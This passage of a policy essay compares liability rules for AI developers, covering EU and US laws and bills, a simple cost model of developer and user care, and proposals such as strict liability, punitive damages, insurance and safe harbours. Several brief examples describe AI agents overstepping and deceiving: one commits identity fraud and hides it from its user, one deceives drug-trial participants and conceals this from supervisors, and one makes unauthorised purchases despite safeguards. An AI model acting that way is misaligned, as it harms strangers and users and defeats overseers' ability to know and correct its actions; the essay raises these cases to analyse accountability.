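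A company cannot use its contract to escape this liability to an injured person. The consumer terms that make users responsible for a chatbot's outputs would therefore not protect an AI company from a claim under the directive.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against companies that use AI and claims for losses that product liability does not cover. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Each member state's own law still governs fault-based claims.

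### American statutes and bills

Mukherjee and Chang worry that an AI system's autonomy will shield its users and developers from liability. If an agent devises its own way of reaching a goal, the user can say that the instruction was innocent, and the developer can say that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The law does not make developers strictly liable, but it prevents defendants from shifting part of the blame to the AI itself.

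The remaining argument about foreseeability is weaker than it looks. General Motors could not have predicted Larsen's crash, but Gibson held that the company only needed to know that such crashes would happen. A developer that knows its agents sometimes exceed their instructions is in much the same position, even if it cannot predict each incident.

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. The protection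 would not cover reckless conduct. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

The two bills divide responsibility differently. The RISE Act would make the professional mostly responsible for checking the AI's output, since professionals have the training to do it. That is reasonable when checking means looking up a court case the AI may have invented, which takes minutes. It is less reasonable for medical advice, because doctors trained to evaluate AI still did worse when it misled them.

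### Failures the law leaves out

Existing law requires companies to do a good deal of planning for user error, some for knowing violations, and the least for malicious misuse, where much depends on what the company knew. But courts mostly deal with particular kinds of injury after they have happened. Mondaq reports that a federal court in New York dismissed a claim that an online gambling company had designed its product to be addictive, because the state's product liability law requires physical injury.

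Many AI harms are purely financial. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer, or a lawyer fined for citing invented cases, would usually have no product liability claim in the United States or the EU. The new EU directive covers some data loss. A family could claim compensation if a defective agent destroyed its photographs, but a company could not if the agent deleted its business records.

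The law also compensates only people who have already suffered harm. A road authority that follows Vision Zero should put up a barrier on a dangerous stretch before anyone dies there, but a developer that knows its model will eventually recommend a fatal dose to someone owes no damages until that happens.

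## Which liability rule for AI developers would fit the principle?

Liability applies after an injury, but a developer that expects to pay for fatal doses has a reason to prevent them. A liability rule fits the principle to the extent that it gives designers a reason to prevent harm even when users fail to do their part.

### When both sides can take care

Economists compare liability rules using a model in which two parties can each make an accident less likely. The legal economist Steven Shavell did much to develop this approach, which he surveys in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). The numbers here are invented.

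Suppose a medical chatbot causes expected harm of 100 a year, all of it to its users. The developer can add an automatic dose check for 20, which lowers the harm to 50. Users can check the answers themselves, which takes time worth 10 and lowers the harm to 70. If both take care, the harm falls to 30.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
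| Users only | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Developer only | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Both | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The best outcome is 60, which requires care from both. Whether they take it depends on who has to pay for the harm:

| Rule | Who takes care | Total cost | Developer bears | Users bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer never liable | Users only | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Strict developer liability, no defence | Developer only | 70 | 70 | 0 |
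| Developer liable for negligence | Both | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Strict developer liability, with a defence of user fault | Both | 60 | 50 | 10 |

If the developer is never liable, it saves nothing by adding the dose check. If it always pays in full, users have no financial reason to check anything. (They would still rather not be poisoned, so the model exaggerates this effect for physical injuries.)

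Under negligence, the developer pays only if it leaves out the dose check. Leaving it out would cost at least 70 in damages, so the developer spends the 20 to include it. Users then bear the remaining harm, which is 50 if they are careless and 30 if they spend 10 on checking, so they check.

Strict liability with a defence of user fault also leads to 60, but through different incentives. Users check because they would lose their compensation if they didn't. The developer has to compensate careful users, which costs it 70 without the dose check and 30 with it, so it spends 20 on the dose check to save 40 in compensation.

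The two rules lead to the same level of care but differ in who bears the remaining 30, the harm from accidents that happen even though everyone was careful. Users bear it under negligence, and the developer bears it under strict liability.

### When users are not careful

Many users will not become careful when they have a financial reason to, although the model assumes they will. Doctors trained to evaluate AI still did worse when it misled them, and a prominent warning had no measurable effect on medical students. So we can suppose that users never check the answers under any liability rule.

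Now suppose instead that the user is a swindler with no money, and the victim is a stranger. He will not take care, because he wants to cause the harm. Prison may deter him, but damages that he cannot pay will not. In both cases only the developer's incentive is left, and the same numbers give the same results:

| Rule | Total cost | Developer bears | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only users are liable | 100 | 0 | 100 |
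| Strict developer liability, no defence | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Developer liable for negligence | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Strict developer liability, but none if the user was at fault | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The last rule works as well as any of the others when users are careful, but it ties for worst when they are careless. If a developer expects its users to be at fault, it also expects to pay no damages, so it leaves out the dose check. The developer's incentive to guard against a mistake therefore weakens as the mistake becomes more predictable, which is the opposite of what Vision Zero requires.

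Some American law already works similarly. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), Iskandar Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts five jurisdictions where people who are even 1 per cent at fault for their own injury recover no damages: Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia.

As an example of a small user mistake, Haykel describes a reporter who logged OpenAI's Operator agent into his grocery account. The agent spent $31.43 on eggs without asking him, despite safeguards meant to prevent such purchases. In those five places, OpenAI could argue that logging the agent in was enough to defeat his claim.

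Reducing damages for user fault is better than refusing them. The dose check costs the developer 20. If the developer pays a share *s* of the harm, the check saves it 50*s*, so it adds the check when *s* is above 40 per cent. A defence of user fault therefore fits the principle only if it is narrow. It should cover only neglect of precautions that ordinary users take in practice, and it should usually reduce a claim without defeating it.

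The developer's care may also achieve less against attackers. If a safeguard costs 20 but swindlers find ways around it, so that it reduces the harm only from 100 to 85, it costs more than it saves. Strict liability would then make the developer pay for the harm without preventing any of it, unless the developer withdrew the product.

### Should whoever uses the AI pay first?

The economist Zhengyang Chen defends a "user-centric" framework in *Operational Responsibility in AI Governance* (*AI and Ethics*, 2026). Chen argues that AI is an instrument, and that the law of instruments places responsibility with the people who use them. In Chen's view, making users answer for the results would give the public clear lines of responsibility and keep human decision-makers accountable. It would also counter imbalances of power, because those who use AI on other people would bear the consequences.

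Chen seems to use "users" to mean mainly deployers, such as a company that puts a chatbot on its website. The Air Canada case shows the attraction of holding deployers liable. As Haykel recounts, the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A Canadian tribunal held in 2024 that the airline was responsible for the information on its website, whether or not it came from a chatbot, so Moffatt did not have to find out who had trained the model.

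Holding deployers liable prevents less harm if they can do little about the problem. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models whether developers or operators should be liable. It finds that operator liability can be desirable only if it leads operators to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology develops. A pharmacy can monitor its chatbot by having a pharmacist review a sample of its answers each week. But people who use an agent soon stop reading its approval requests, and liability for the result may not make them much more attentive.

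The framework suits a parent at home asking a general chatbot about a dose much less well. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* argues that focusing on individual responsibility hides systemic failures. That criticism applies more to the AI companies' consumer terms than to Chen, who accepts that developers also have obligations. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is also the deployer, so there is a good case for making it pay first, even on Chen's reasoning.

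### Reasonable care or strict liability?

Supporters of a negligence rule want developers to pay only when they have been careless. Hong Wu argues in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* that calling an AI activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability, and that courts should examine what each party actually did. TechNet (2026), a technology trade association, says that judging developers by whether they acted reasonably would balance accountability with innovation.

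TechNet also claims, mistakenly, that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety, because developers pay however careful they were. In the model, a strictly liable developer spends 20 on the dose check because the check reduces the damages it has to pay.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks a negligence rule would miss AI developers' most important decisions. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he observes that when the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask AI companies only whether they followed established safety practices, not whether it was reasonable to build a system with the abilities theirs has.

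Courts can require more care than is customary in an industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, although few tugboats had one. This was a breach because a receiver was cheap compared with the loss it could prevent. An AI company could likewise be negligent for omitting a cheap safeguard that its competitors also omit. But a judge would find it much harder to decide that a company should have trained a different model.

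The biggest weakness of negligence may be that victims have to prove causation. A victim must usually show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury. With careless users, the dose check prevents 50 of 100 injuries. If nothing distinguishes those 50 from the rest, each victim can show only a 50% chance that the check would have helped, which falls just short of the standard. The developer then pays nobody and has no reason to add the check.

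Under strict liability, victims need only show that the AI system caused the injury. TechNet points out that even this can be difficult, because an output depends on the training data, later modifications and the user's own input. Two proposals could help:

- Haykel suggests shifting the burden of proof. If an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the court would presume the developer liable unless it showed that it had met the applicable standards or, where none existed, had reasonable safeguards.
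- Mukherjee and Chang propose drawing a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved. The court would examine what goal each system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, then trace these features back to human decisions.

Both depend on records that only the companies have, so neither would work without a duty to keep and disclose them.

### A strict-liability bill in Rhode Island

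Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to cover harm for which nobody may currently be liable. In his example, someone tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals strangers' identities with fraudulent emails and hides this from the user. The victims might be unable to name any precaution that the developer should have taken. Weil argues that the developer should pay if the user and everyone who modified the system are innocent.

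The Senate sponsor, Victoria Gu, said the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms from AI" (What's Up Newp, 2025). In March 2025 a committee recommended holding it for further study (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025). State House members introduced a similar bill in February 2026.

The newer bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), would make a developer liable, however careful it had been, if two conditions held. First, the AI's conduct would be negligent, an intentional wrong or a crime if a sane adult had engaged in it. Second, neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended that conduct or negligently caused it. The bill excludes defamation.

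A pharmacist who recommended ten times the right dose would probably be negligent, so a chatbot that did so would meet the first condition. But if the software firm that adapted the model had carelessly caused the error, the bill would not make the developer strictly liable. The developer would also not be strictly liable for a swindler's fraud, because the swindler intended it. The bill therefore imposes strict liability only when nobody further down the chain was careless or intended the harm, which leaves the developer with the least incentive to prevent harm where other people predictably fail.

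One of its defences is also generous to developers. A developer would escape liability, even under existing law, by showing that its model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. If a chatbot made no more dosing errors than a careful pharmacist, its developer could argue that the defence applied even though an inexpensive automatic check would have prevented most of those errors. Vision Zero starts from the fact that careful people make mistakes, so a designer must do more than match a careful person.

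TechNet also objects to another part of the bill, which lets a court presume that an AI had the intent a human would have had in its place, because it thinks this wrongly treats software as a person. The objection does not seem very serious, since the presumption only gives courts a way to classify harmful conduct, and its purpose is to make a company pay. But the presumption would make intentional wrongs easier to prove.

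### Harms larger than any company could pay for

No liability rule gives a company a full incentive to prevent a harm that would bankrupt it. Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, and its model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million. It would not spend $50 million to remove the danger, although doing so would prevent twenty times that amount in expected harm.

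Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making developers pay for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

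American courts would have to change a good deal to allow this. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and that judges dislike punitive awards far above the compensation. In his example, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation. In the Tesla case, three attorneys general asked for a limit of three times the compensation, which would reduce the punitive award in Weil's example to $30 million, or 1.5 per cent of the expected harm.

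The calculation also assumes that every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion to give developers the right incentive. And a jury would have to decide whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.2 per cent or 0.002 per cent, which changes the award a hundredfold. Weil replies that regulators must make similar estimates, at least implicitly, before anything has gone wrong. That is fair, but a mistaken rule is easier to revise than a $2 billion award.

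The proposal fails if a catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first. It could even encourage developers to prevent the smaller accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil conceded this problem and argued that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is connected with the catastrophic risk. A developer would then gain little by preventing only the smaller harms.

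Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. The insurer would examine the risk before release, and a developer could deploy the model only if it found affordable cover or showed that it had enough capital of its own. This gives a cautious outsider a say in whether the model is released and makes the developer pay for risk before any harm occurs.

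Insurance alone, however, probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if the customer owes nothing, the insurer has no reason to care how safe the model is. Insurers can also go bankrupt, so a trillion-dollar harm remains largely uncovered.

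The United States dealt with this problem for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to insure themselves up to a limit and capped their liability at that limit. Weil opposes copying the Act for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

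However, if the damages from that risk would exceed what developers can pay, even Weil's approach cannot make them bear all of it. For the most serious harms, there is a strong case for rules that apply before release, whichever liability rule is used.

### Protection for developers who meet a standard

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it does certain things in advance. Haykel presents it as a "carrot". Companies would let auditors in and disclose more because doing so would no longer expose them to lawsuits.

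SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would let the state's attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI developers. A developer that passed an audit of its most serious risks would gain a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The safe harbour in the federal RISE Act is narrower and covers only use by professionals.

In the two-party model, a safe harbour works like negligence if the standard requires the dose check. The developer spends 20, users check the answers because they bear the remaining harm, and the total is 60. If the standard requires only paperwork, the developer does that and skips the dose check. The total is 80 plus the cost of the paperwork, or 100 plus that cost if users are careless.

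Haykel gives several reasons to expect weak standards. The private certifiers in the California bill would need developers as customers, so they might compete by being lenient. An audit might be out of date before the certificate expired. The attorney general could withdraw a certifier's authority but might lack the expertise to know when to do so. And developers with poor safety practices could choose not to take part.

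A partial shield keeps more of the developer's incentive to prevent harm. One version that Haykel discusses would protect a certified developer from claims by customers who chose the product, but not from claims by bystanders. This is an improvement, since customers can at least switch to another developer. But the parent with the wrong dose would still have to rely on a contract that few people read, so this rule suits companies buying AI better than the public.

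### Compensation without fault, and prevention without liability

A *no-fault fund* pays injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Haykel points to the American vaccine injury programme, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. A similar fund for AI agents could cover losses that few people would sue over, such as unauthorised purchases.

A fund compensates victims well but can be bad at preventing harm. If every developer pays the same contribution, adding the dose check saves a developer almost nothing. Basing contributions on each developer's record would restore the incentive, but this requires accident data that hardly exist yet. Haykel warns that if membership is voluntary, the safest developers may leave to avoid subsidising the rest. The American oil spill fund is better designed because it can pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever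 was responsible.

Sweden mostly relied on other tools for its road designers, including crash-test ratings, joint investigations and purchasing rules. In the model, these tools work if they make it expensive enough to leave out the dose check. For example, the developer adds the check without any lawsuit if a poor safety rating would lose it more than 20 in sales. But Weil notes that customers can press a company to protect them, while strangers it harms cannot. Ratings therefore work better against wrong doses than against fraud, unless a large buyer such as a government also demands protection for strangers.

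The two approaches can support each other. Belin and Tillgren suggest that a future Swedish law might mainly confirm a norm designers had already accepted. AI ratings and accident investigations could similarly establish what good practice is, which courts need to know before they can call a developer careless.

Liability can also discourage investigation, because a company that records a near miss creates evidence that a victim's lawyer may later use. This can lead to missing evidence, as with the crash data in *Benavides*. In the Swedish joint investigations, by contrast, nobody had to admit fault.

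Protecting all safety information from lawsuits would go too far, because victims could prove very little. American aviation law has a useful compromise. Lawyers may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, but they can still obtain the underlying facts. An AI investigator's conclusions could have the same protection while the logs remained available to the court. The law would also have to require companies to report incidents and penalize concealment, because they have the most reason to hide the most embarrassing ones.

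### Innovation and open-weight models

Strict liability can keep a product off the market, which is sometimes the right result. Suppose a product earns its developer 60 before safety spending. Taking care costs 20, and strangers still suffer harm of 50. Under negligence, a developer that takes care does not pay for that harm, so it releases the product and earns 40, although strangers lose more than it gains. Under strict liability, it would pay for the harm and lose 10, so it does not release the product. Weil has cases like this in mind when he argues that strict liability discourages innovation only where the risks exceed the benefits.

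But suppose the product also brings benefits of 30 to people who don't pay for it, such as researchers who build on the work. Releasing it is then worthwhile, because the total benefit is 90 and the total cost is 70, but a strictly liable developer would still refuse. Weil proposes subsidising such benefits directly, and a subsidy of just over 10 would be enough here. That is sound in principle, but governments would have to identify the right projects, and a company may face the liability years before it receives a subsidy.

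Open-weight developers are the most exposed to this problem, because they give away much of what they create. TechNet fears that they would have to pay for uses they neither knew about nor controlled. Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) goes further, claiming that the original developer of any model can see or control little, if anything, about how others use it. That is broadly true of downloaded models but not of hosted ones.

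In *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, called for strict liability for general-purpose AI, including open-source systems, even non-commercial ones. The argument for including them is that a free model can cause as serious an injury as a paid one. However, a university laboratory with no revenue could not pay for a serious injury, so the rule would mostly discourage it from publishing its models.

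Negligence is a fairly good fit for the open-weight developer's task of testing before release, since a court could ask whether the tests were adequate and whether release was reasonable given the results. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified open model to build a bioweapon. But he notes that if an open release helps rivals catch up, and the competitive pressure leads another company to be careless, no court would trace the resulting harm back to the first developer. He therefore suggests that some direct regulation of open models may be warranted.

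### Matching the rule to the user's failure

Strict developer liability with a narrow defence seems to fit the principle best for *user error*, at least where a hosted chatbot causes serious physical injury. It gives the developer a reason to look for improvements that no court has yet thought of. Judges also would not have to decide how a company should have trained its model, which is harder than deciding whether a parent ignored a clear, specific warning about the dose.

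A negligence rule would produce much the same care if courts were well informed and causation were easy to prove, but neither is likely soon. If a business deploys the model, it should be liable to the injured person first, then be able to recover from the developer whatever part of the loss the model caused. Refunds or a compensation fund would handle minor losses better.

Liability for *knowing violations* should often start with the deployer. A hospital can train its staff, block public chatbots on its computers and offer a safe alternative, so making it liable to patients whose records leak gives it a reason to do all three. An employee who knowingly breaks the rules is still to blame and may face discipline. The developer should be liable if it neglected an affordable safeguard against a violation it could foresee.

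Krook proposes stricter rules for users. Knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards would be an offence, and users would be strictly liable for crimes that arise from commonly known risks of AI agents. The offence makes sense, with an exception for people testing the safeguards. Strict liability is harder to reconcile with Vision Zero, because users may know that agents make mistakes and still be unable to prevent them.

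*Malicious misuse* calls for more limited developer liability. Strict liability for every crime would make developers pay for harm that criminals would have done anyway. A negligence rule avoids some of this, because developers pay only if they left out a safeguard that was worth its cost. Courts could also borrow the crashworthiness rule, under which a carmaker pays only for the additional injury its design caused. If a swindler took €1 million with a poorly safeguarded model and would have taken €700,000 without it, the developer would owe €300,000. The swindler's intent should not defeat the victims' claim, since the safeguard was meant to prevent deliberate misuse. In practice, the €700,000 would be hard to estimate, and no sum paid after a bioweapon attack would be adequate.

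Vision Zero does not determine who should bear the 30 that remains in the model after everyone has taken care. There are reasons to choose the developer, which profits from the product and can spread the cost over all its customers through the price. But customers who rarely ask about anything dangerous would then subsidise those who often do, and a free chatbot might stop being free. People who agree about the designer's task can still disagree about this question of fairness and insurance.

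The principle does not require liability if other measures achieve the same ends. If regulators made the dose check compulsory and a public fund compensated the people the check failed to protect, the developer would have done its task without any lawsuits.
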